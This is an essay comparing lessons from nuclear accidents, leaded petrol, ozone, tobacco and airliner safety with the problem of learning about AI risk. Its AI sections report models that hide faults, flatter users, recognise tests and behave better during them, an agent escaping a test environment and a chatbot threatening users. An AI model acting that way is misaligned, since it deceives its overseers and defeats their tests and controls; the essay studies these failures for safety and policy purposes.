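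On the second bomb, the impact turned the switch to "armed", overriding the control that had saved the first bomb, but it also broke the switch's contacts. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), this bomb was not close to exploding because its parachute had not opened and its high-voltage battery never started.

The investigators urged the Air Force to speed up a programme, already under way, to remove the cords that had pulled out the pins. The Pentagon also replaced the switch, according to Trench Art's *Too Damn Close*. In the late 1960s, after further accidents, officials capped the risk of accidental detonation at one in a million per year for the whole arsenal. Yet in the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found they could not predict how some weapons would behave in a crash or a fire, or even calculate how unsafe those weapons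 were. Senior officials reasoned that no weapon had ever gone off by accident, so it was acceptable to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually.

The other near miss was a false alarm in the Soviet Union. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking such warnings, decided that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported the warning as a false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that sunlight had reflected off high clouds above an American missile base. The satellite, the base and the sun were lined up that night, an alignment that occurs only near an equinox.

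The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle, so that a reflection could not cause a false reading in both. Engineers later changed the software and hardware to filter out such reflections. Petrov's superiors investigated him, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system they had rushed into service.

How close this incident came to nuclear war is still disputed. Pavel Podvig, who helped write the 2000 analysis, told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that nobody would have launched anything because of that warning. Petrov was several levels below the people who could order a strike, false alarms were fairly common, and Soviet procedure required several confirmations, including evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If Podvig is right, the system had more safeguards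 than the popular story suggests, and Petrov was only one of them.

Engineers learned about specific faults from both incidents without the disaster those faults could have caused. An explosion at Goldsboro would have been a catastrophe for North Carolina, but the world could have recovered from it unless someone had mistaken it for the start of a war, a danger raised in a 1959 Sandia study. People could therefore learn a good deal about preventing nuclear accidents without living through a nuclear war, though this depended partly on luck.

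### How little survival proves

The lack of an accidental explosion was only weak evidence that the weapons were safe enough, though the officials of the 1970s relied on it. If nuclear war has a constant yearly probability p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years is about 20 percent, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 would be lucky but not very surprising.

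The table shows how much 80 years without nuclear war should change the beliefs of someone who initially considered three estimates of the yearly risk equally likely.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Belief in this figure at the start | Belief in this figure after 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 59% |
| 1% | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| 2% | 20% | 33% | 13% |

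This person's average estimate of the yearly risk falls from about 1 percent to 0.6 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 80 peaceful years rule out only yearly risks above 3.7 percent. The risk has also changed from year to year, so a calm decade is weak evidence about the risk during a crisis.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that records of survival are biased as well as short. The bias arises with disasters that could kill everyone who might record them. If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50 percent chance of a disaster that kills all observers nine times in ten, about 500 would suffer the disaster, and observers would survive on about 50 of them. Observers would also live on the 500 planets that escaped it, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 percent, would have the disaster in their past. Inhabitants who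 estimated the risk from how often such disasters appear in the records of inhabited planets would put it at 9 percent instead of 50. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance that observers survive it, the true risk is (1 − P + PQ)/Q times the apparent one, so the underestimate gets worse as Q gets smaller.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, among others, denies that this is a bias. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues, roughly, that survivors should also count their own survival as evidence. A prisoner who lives through a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet that has never had a disaster wonder whether the risk was 50 percent or 10 percent. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 would be inhabited and free of disaster at the higher risk, and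 900 at the lower one. On Thomas's view, the absence of disaster therefore favours the lower risk by 1.8 to 1. If the inhabitants take their existence for granted and look only at inhabited planets, 91 percent of those would be free of disaster at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower one, which favours the lower risk by only 1.09 to 1.

For nuclear weapons, Thomas's reading seems better. People were already alive when the risk began in 1945, and they could have predicted that peace was more likely if the risk was low. Most nuclear wars would also leave survivors, so any bias is small. But accepting the objection only restores the figures in the table, which are not very reassuring. Near misses are more informative because they leave witnesses and happen more often than disasters. For example, 30 accidental operations of a switch revealed more about the danger than 16 years without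 an accidental explosion did.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that AI developers face a problem of this kind, because at some point somebody will run the first system able to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He calls this the "first critical try" because nobody will be left to try again if the developers have got alignment wrong. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), the institute he founded stated in 2025 that artificial superintelligence "will be able to destroy us".

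Even if developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, they may still be able to learn something useful beforehand. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, agreed in 2022 that the first critical try has to succeed. But he complained that Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim, which Christiano rejected, that earlier experiments and failures can teach developers nothing about alignment. Researchers can build small models that misbehave in known ways, try to detect the fault by examining the models' internals, and see which remedies work. He thought the need to succeed the first time made the scientific problem somewhat harder and the institutional problem much harder, since nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds a more powerful system.

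The first atomic test supports this distinction. The physicists had to be right about the atmosphere the first time, and they learned enough beforehand to be confident. AI researchers have no comparable calculation, and they do not know which quantities to exaggerate to show that a model with certain abilities will remain under control. Air also behaves the same whether or not it is being measured, while a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

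The alignment researcher John Wentworth has listed several ways in which learning from earlier systems could fail. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an essay written in reply, tests them on an imaginary AI system about as capable as a large team of brilliant people. Its developers have trained it to accept correction, but imperfectly, and they watch it with extreme care. The essay groups Wentworth's reasons into three dangers and guesses how likely each is to end in disaster:

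- The system's abilities might suddenly jump beyond what its safeguards can handle (25 percent).
- It might hide its faults, either because it intends to deceive or because training rewarded answers that merely looked good (50 percent).
- The developers might misunderstand what they want from it, and the system might persuade them that it had met their aims when it had not (70 percent).

If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. The essay concludes that careful iteration would probably, but not certainly, fail. The probabilities are guesses, but they show how someone can believe that something can be learned and still expect disaster.

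Much of the disagreement is about how much people can learn about an AI system's aims from its behaviour. The essay argues that they can study those aims by making the system believe that nobody is watching, much as someone who suspects that beavers build dams to silence running water can play the sound through a loudspeaker and see whether they cover it. A commenter objects that training can reward a system for appearing to search its own mind for faults but can't check whether it really does, and that researchers who rely on such indirect signs usually end up measuring something else. The objection is strongest for tests of behaviour alone. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal workings, though their methods are still crude.

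Other people doubt that there will be a single critical try. If AI improves gradually, the first system that seriously misbehaves will probably be too weak to do irreparable damage. Its failure would be a warning shot, limited but serious enough to show that a much worse failure is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this, and OpenAI relied on a similar belief when it defended iterative deployment. Oldenburg and Papyshev add that people who warn of extinction and people who promise abundance both treat the future as settled, which narrows the policies that governments consider.

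The record so far mostly fits the gradual view. People noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, and OpenAI noticed when an agent escaped from a restricted test environment in 2026. But the record contains only the failures that somebody detected, so it would not include a model that successfully hid its aims. Ćirković and his colleagues described a similar gap. Gradual changes in design can also have abrupt effects. When Bravo's designers changed the fuel, the yield was more than twice what they had predicted. They had calculated an upper limit, so the aircraft were still far enough away.

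Whether AI's first serious failure will be survivable therefore depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear and whether people can detect a system that is hiding its faults. The histories of nuclear weapons and AI don't settle either question, but they do show that developers who expect gradual progress still need a margin of safety in case they are wrong.

### Open weights: a release nobody can recall

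AI developers already take an irreversible step when they publish a model's weights. They give up the ability to withdraw the model, which OpenAI used to pull its flattering update in 2025, and they lose the option value of waiting.

A developer can try to reduce the danger beforehand by leaving some material out of the training data. In a made-up example, a company's last open-weight model scored 30 percent on a hacking test, and its next one would score 90 percent. Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowers the new model's score to 80 percent.

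This is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model. Users can easily remove a habit of refusing dangerous requests, but teaching a model something it never learned takes more work. Anyone with the weights, suitable examples and enough computing power can still train the model further, so the barrier is not permanent. In the example, the precaution also cancels only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which leaves most of the ability in place. A real developer could easily get a similar result, because finding and exploiting security flaws depends largely on general programming skill, which the developer would want to keep.

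A jump from 30 to 80 percent would also limit what the company could learn from earlier releases. Even if nobody had done serious harm with the previous model, that would be weak evidence that a model so much better at hacking would be safe.

Suppose the company first offers the model through its own interface for 12 days and then publishes the weights. During those 12 days, it can still withdraw the model if users find a serious fault. Once the weights are public, it can no longer do so, and finding a fault can only help it improve the next model.

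An open release can still be reasonable, because most faults are minor and defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in their software. But the developer has to judge before publication whether the worst plausible misuse would be tolerable. A longer period of controlled access would give it more evidence for that judgement. Twelve days would be long enough to expose a fault like ChatGPT's flattery, but probably not one that attackers need months to learn to exploit.

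## Can harm be seen and traced? Leaded petrol, ozone and tobacco

People can survive a failure and still learn nothing from it if they don't notice the harm or don't connect it to its cause. Harm can be hard to detect or trace when victims fall ill years after exposure, or when it is spread so thinly over many people that no single case looks unusual. The people who know about it may also conceal it.

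A harm can be small for each person and still be large across a population. Suppose a pollutant lowers the IQ of each exposed child by 3 points. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so no parent or doctor could notice the loss in one child. But the share of exposed children scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would rise from 2.3 to 3.6 percent. Researchers who compared 400 exposed children with 400 unexposed ones would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in IQ. They could not make this comparison if the pollutant had reached every child.

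### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking (burning fuel unevenly). Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became delirious. Five died and about 35 others suffered severe neurological symptoms. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) recounts that the industry blamed such victims for careless working habits. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and its makers suspended sales in spring 1925.

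Before the US Public Health Service's hearing on 20 May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government realised the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes his testimony that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would probably fail to recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead.

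A committee of experts then examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. None of the men could have used the fuel for more than about three years. The committee warned that wider use might create different hazards and asked for publicly funded research to continue. Sales resumed, but Congress never funded the research.

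The leaded petrol industry paid for most of the research. Bridbord and Hanson write that it could restrict what its scientists published, and that the vast majority of relevant studies before the early 1970s favoured it. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that people naturally absorb some lead and get rid of it, and that anyone who claimed harm should produce the data. Such data were hard to produce because until the 1940s no instrument could measure small enough quantities of lead.

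Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem by accident while measuring lead in rocks and meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air and his equipment kept spoiling the results. He built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories and used a mass spectrometer, an instrument that Alfred Nier had perfected for the Manhattan Project. In 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would. Kehoe had mistaken a common level of lead for a natural one. Leaded petrol at its peak raised the concentration of lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level, according to the review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*.

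The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson, two young employees who led the drafting, relied on the agency's view that the Clean Air Act did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. The industry opposed them, and so did many public health scientists, because the worst poisoning came from old paint and some people feared that a campaign against petrol would draw money away from that problem. The industry warned that the rule might close as many as 50 refineries. One small, old refinery closed, purportedly because of the lead rules.

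Much of the early reduction in leaded petrol came about because lead ruins catalytic converters, rather than because it harms health. Car makers were fitting converters to reduce other pollutants, so new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol. In 1979 Herbert Needleman linked the lead in children's teeth to poorer learning in the classroom. In June 1984 Mielke, who had found high levels of lead in the soil of inner-city Baltimore, urged Congress to ban leaded petrol, and the EPA responded by requiring rapid cuts from January 1986. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with elevated blood lead fell by 98 percent. This is strong evidence that petrol had been a major source, although regulators had also acted against lead in paint.

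The rest of the world took longer. The UN Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop selling it, in July 2021, almost 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey.

UNEP estimates that each year the phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion. The savings figure is rough. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces it to a 2010 study that counted lower crime among the main benefits, and lead's effect on crime is much harder to establish than its effect on blood. In 2022 Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by 824 million points, an average of less than 3 points each, which is about the size of the loss in the example above.

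The harm from leaded petrol was hard to see because it was delayed and thinly spread, but Henderson had described the danger before most of the harm happened. The committee had also identified the research that might have revealed the harm, but nobody independent of the industry had both the duty and the money to do it.

### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had found that tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. They replaced poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. CFCs are safe to breathe in small amounts and hardly react with anything. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected traces of them throughout the atmosphere, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

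Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually happened to the gases. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Molina and Rowland calculated in 1974 that the chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields people from the radiation that causes most skin cancer. The main reactions are

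Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar action around that time, although nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone from CFCs. These bans were a mild form of precautionary restriction, because other propellants were cheap and the bans did not cover refrigerators. They were also too narrow. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back to about its earlier peak.

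Meanwhile, the scientific case seemed to be getting weaker. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16 percent of ozone would eventually be lost. By 1984, its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 percent, so a regulator who followed the latest figure would have seen less reason to act.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station in October had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. An American satellite had measured the same loss, but its processing software had flagged such low readings as probable errors. The British team could recognise the change because the station had measured ozone since 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but no model had predicted so deep a hole over Antarctica, because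 the models left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They knew about the ozone hole but had no proof of its cause. Measurements from aircraft over Antarctica that month showed that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, was highest. Once they had this proof, governments strengthened the treaty, agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs entirely.

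Governments were able to agree partly because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes too. Rich countries stood to gain more from avoiding skin cancer than they would spend on replacing the gases. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so. It also required regular scientific reviews, so governments could start with a modest cut and tighten it later.

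The industry did resist. Casper and colleagues, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, count ozone among the cases in which companies promoted doubt to delay regulation. But in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits.

The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery over Antarctica would therefore come about 90 years after the warning, even though governments acted unusually early. A 2009 simulation led by NASA scientists suggested that about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065 without the treaty.

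The medical review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* calls CFCs the same error as leaded petrol. The comparison is fair for how companies introduced them, since nobody tested either for effects on a global scale, but governments responded very differently. With ozone, independent scientists could describe the mechanism and check it against a record from before the damage. Researchers had no such record for lead until Patterson worked out the natural level.

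### Tobacco and disclosure

Smoking is easier to study than leaded petrol or ozone loss, because researchers can compare smokers with non-smokers. By the early 1950s they had strong evidence of a link with lung cancer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses tobacco to show how concealment can delay a response even when outsiders have such evidence. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they promoted doubt, which one executive called "our product". From 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported organisations that called for more studies.

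The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Lawsuits eventually revealed much of what the companies had known. In 1998, more than 40 years after the evidence of harm appeared, the companies reached a settlement with American states and territories that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

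The California report concludes that developers of frontier models should disclose their internal risk assessments and research findings, and that outsiders should verify their claims. Disclosure alone would not be enough, since tobacco companies confused the public about evidence that anyone could read. The report says it is not accusing AI companies of sharing the tobacco industry's motives. The comparison still applies, because even an honest company has a commercial reason to stop looking for harm once its product seems safe.

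Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers they find, because a court may later treat the document as proof that the company knew. A rule that only covers existing records could therefore encourage developers to keep fewer. To produce useful evidence, the rule has to require developers to assess the dangers.

### How trial and error can hide faults in AI

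John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if they can see its problems and keep fixing them, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where people can't. Two well-known cases are that an AI's abilities could leap suddenly or that it could deliberately deceive people, but Wentworth thinks more ordinary failures are at least as important.

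In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the money is to stop the program from reporting its errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer hears about it. Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, works in a similar way. Training removes many of the faults that raters notice but also favours the faults they tend to miss, even if the model is too weak to plan deception.

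The evidence supports much of this. In the experiment described earlier, human feedback made models more convincing but no more accurate, and users' ratings helped make ChatGPT too flattering in 2025. But users soon noticed the flattery, so training on approval doesn't hide every fault it causes.

Developers may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI model for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works and spreads around the world, but nobody has asked whether people could turn it into a bomb. Even a warning might not help if the recipient can't check it. Wentworth compares this to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, another says it is for seeing distant places, and the lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right.

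Trial and error also needs a result that people can measure fairly soon. In an example Wentworth borrows from Paul Christiano, a campaigner can try many messages and learn which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but can't learn this way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. A chatbot developer has much the same problem, because it can count how often users come back but can't easily measure whether the conversations improved their lives.

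Wentworth uses leaded petrol as a historical example because a laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to show the harm. This is largely true of the petrol's effects on intelligence, and it supports the claim that short trials can miss a serious hazard. But Wentworth's argument understates how much people could foresee, since Henderson predicted slow, widespread poisoning from what doctors already knew about lead.

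One objection is that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that twentieth-century technology was not powerful enough to wipe people out. This is reasonable, but whether AI will become powerful enough to make hidden faults fatal is a separate claim. To the objection that anything capable of killing everyone would be conspicuous, he answers that the conditions for a disaster may build up quietly. For instance, some technology might slowly make people less intelligent or more aggressive, as lead did, though he doesn't consider that particular story highly probable.

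Another answer to Wentworth is that developers can check a model with some measures that they never use in training, so the model has no training incentive to look good on them. These checks are useful, as are the experiments on a model's aims that *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* proposed, but each covers only a fault that somebody has thought of. OpenAI, for example, began to test releases for sycophancy after users had found it.

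Some harms from AI could be as thinly spread as the harm from lead. Casper and colleagues note that developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but such models still describe different groups of people in subtly different ways. A job applicant rejected because of such a difference sees only one rejection, and someone would have to compare thousands of decisions to find the pattern. The long ozone record from Antarctica suggests another precaution, which is to measure things that AI might gradually change, such as how well students write unaided, before nearly everyone uses it.

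### Does evidence have to come first?

In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. A few days earlier, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) had argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

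Bommasani and colleagues did want governments to act. They called for more transparency from developers, better monitoring of harm, and more research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint setting out how to respond to possible discoveries, such as a specific dangerous capability. People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous could then agree in advance on what to do if it does.

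Critics suspected that the demand for evidence would serve as a reason to wait. The newsletter Transformer observed in 2024 that many of those demanding evidence were sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI and opposed SB 1047. Casper and colleagues called the proposed milestones too vague to tell when researchers had met them. They also complained that five of the 17 writers had company ties that the article did not list. That is a good reason to want disclosure, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

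Their stronger objection is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Researchers study what they can measure and often depend on the industry for money. A clean record is also weak evidence against a kind of failure that has not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

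Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner. Requirements to register frontier models, assess their risks and protect whistleblowers, for example, produce the missing evidence.

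This answers much of the case for waiting, and it fits the history of lead. Even if the 1926 committee was right that it lacked grounds for a ban, the government could have required independent monitoring of lead in air and blood. Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the cost of such rules as practically negligible, because the cost depends on how much paperwork a law demands and from whom. Process rules work best for evidence that developers can produce. A slow change in the wider population may not show up in a company's records, so public bodies have to look for it themselves.

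The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Rishi Bommasani later became a lead writer of the California report, which calls for policies that generate evidence and counts modelling and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. It notes that we can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. Molina and Rowland's chemistry was evidence of this kind. AI researchers have no equally reliable theory of how a more capable model will behave. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether a credible prediction, without observed damage, can justify a substantive rule such as a ban on training certain models.

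### Models that recognise tests

Testing is the most direct way to get evidence about a model before release, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous fault and a test exposes nine out of ten faulty models. A model that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being faulty. But if every faulty model recognises the test and behaves well during it, they all pass, and the chance stays at 10 percent. The developer learns nothing from the result, even though it looks just as reassuring.

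This is the worst case, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that developers should report how much recognition changes behaviour, and in which direction, as well as how often it occurs. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during its own audits, it found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. According to cheema, the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer than it was. Monitoring models in use could catch some of what tests miss, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are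 weakening.

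## Does experience carry over to new designs? Airliners and reactors

Finding the cause of a failure helps prevent the next one only if the lesson still applies to whatever people build next. Airliners are the usual example of lessons carrying over. Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that civil aviation accidents have killed about 185,000 people, but a passenger on a US airline now has less than a 1 in 98 million chance of dying in one. Governments regulate nuclear reactors in much the same way, yet reactor engineers have found it harder to learn from experience.

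### How airliners became safe

Airlines had 51 fatal crashes in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At the same rate, there would now be more than 7,000 a year, according to a book review published by the London School of Economics. Boeing figures cited by the Flight Safety Foundation show that jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* gives the airline industry's own figure for 2021 to 2025 as one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, or about 0.18 per million.

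MIT professor Arnold Barnett has tracked the risk to passengers worldwide. The table combines his figures as MIT News and the Flight Safety Foundation report them.

| Period | Chance of death each time a passenger boards |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

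Much of this improvement came from studying crashes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines or approve aircraft. This separation matters because the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may have approved the faulty part. The board can only recommend changes, but the FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires every owner of the affected type to inspect or alter it by a set date, so a single crash can lead to repairs on thousands of aircraft.

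Near misses were harder to learn from, because pilots who admitted a mistake risked punishment. In December 1974 an airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same ridge six weeks earlier for the same reason, but the airline warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the FAA set up a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to confess to the agency that could punish them. LSE Business Review's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) says the system collects thousands of reports a month and that people who report a mistake receive immunity.

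In 1997 the FAA and the industry founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which uses reports and flight data to find dangers before they cause a crash. It learned, for example, that pilots were starting to ignore an alarm for approaching terrain because it often sounded when there was no danger. The team worked out what triggered the false alarms and reduced them. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, and credits the team's work along with new aircraft and regulations. It is hard to tell how much the team contributed, because flying was becoming safer elsewhere too, and fatal crashes were already so rare that a few more or fewer would change the percentage a lot.

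### The Comet crashes of 1954

In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It flew much higher than propeller aircraft, so its cabin had to withstand almost twice the usual difference in pressure. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets while de Havilland altered everything its engineers imagined could have caused the crash, from the controls to the turbine blades. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* notes that the engineers did not consider fatigue of the fuselage (cracks that grow under repeated loads). Comets returned to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate.

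Investigators then put a complete fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of many flights. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a rupture would not blow the evidence apart. The fuselage had already made 1,230 flights, and after about 1,830 more simulated flights it split at the corner of a squarish window. Tests with a scale model suggested where wreckage from such a break-up would have fallen. Searchers there recovered part of the Elba aircraft's roof within hours, and it had a fatigue crack beside a similar window.

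De Havilland had tested a Comet fuselage for fatigue, and it had lasted 16,000 cycles, well beyond the aircraft's intended life of 10,000. But the company had previously pumped that fuselage up to twice its working pressure, more than the rules required, to prove its strength. The extra pressure changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The aircraft that carried passengers had never had this treatment, so the test made them seem dangerously safer than they were. The one that crashed near Elba had made only 1,290 pressurised flights.

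Later designs had rounded windows, and from 1956 British rules required fatigue tests on a cabin not previously used for strength tests. The broadest lesson was that engineers should expect to be wrong about fatigue. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes how designers had tried to build structures that would not crack in service. They now also built them to survive a crack until an inspector could find it, for instance by giving the load another path if one part broke. This helped with unforeseen faults in designs quite unlike the Comet.

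Airliners still failed from fatigue. A Boeing 707 lost its tailplane in 1977, and a 737 lost part of its cabin roof in 1988. Regulators also used to exempt some new designs from full-scale tests because they resembled designs already tested, but regulators no longer allow this.

### What a clean record proves

The reasoning about years without nuclear war applies to any clean record. The highest failure rate p that n trials without a failure leave plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would make such a record only 5 percent likely:

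(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent.

The FAA requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion hours between failures. Showing this by experience alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight. Even 10,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day would need about a century to accumulate that many hours.

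Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that making a program safe enough for an aircraft by repeatedly testing and repairing it would take too long. In one experiment, programmers removed bugs one at a time, and the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. But each remaining bug caused failures less often, so it took longer to find. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to be safe enough, and finding the last bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

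Engineers can often make hardware more reliable by duplicating it. If two parts each fail on one flight in 10,000, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same flight only once in 100 million. Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so they do not fail independently. Writing the programs separately is not much of a solution. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions written separately from the same specification and ran each on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

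### Downer's explanation

John Downer of the University of Bristol set out the resulting puzzle in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) and developed it in his book *Rational Accidents* (2024). Tests and calculations should not be able to show that a new airliner is as reliable as regulators require, yet airliners that have since flown millions of hours have mostly turned out about as reliable as the regulators said.

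Downer argues that regulators get this right because they rely on the record of earlier aircraft much more than they admit. A new airliner closely resembles its predecessors, so regulators can check that the changes do no harm and assume that the new plane will perform about as well. Slow change also keeps old lessons useful, since much of what investigators learn from a crash concerns a particular part in particular conditions. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, although both promised large fuel savings.

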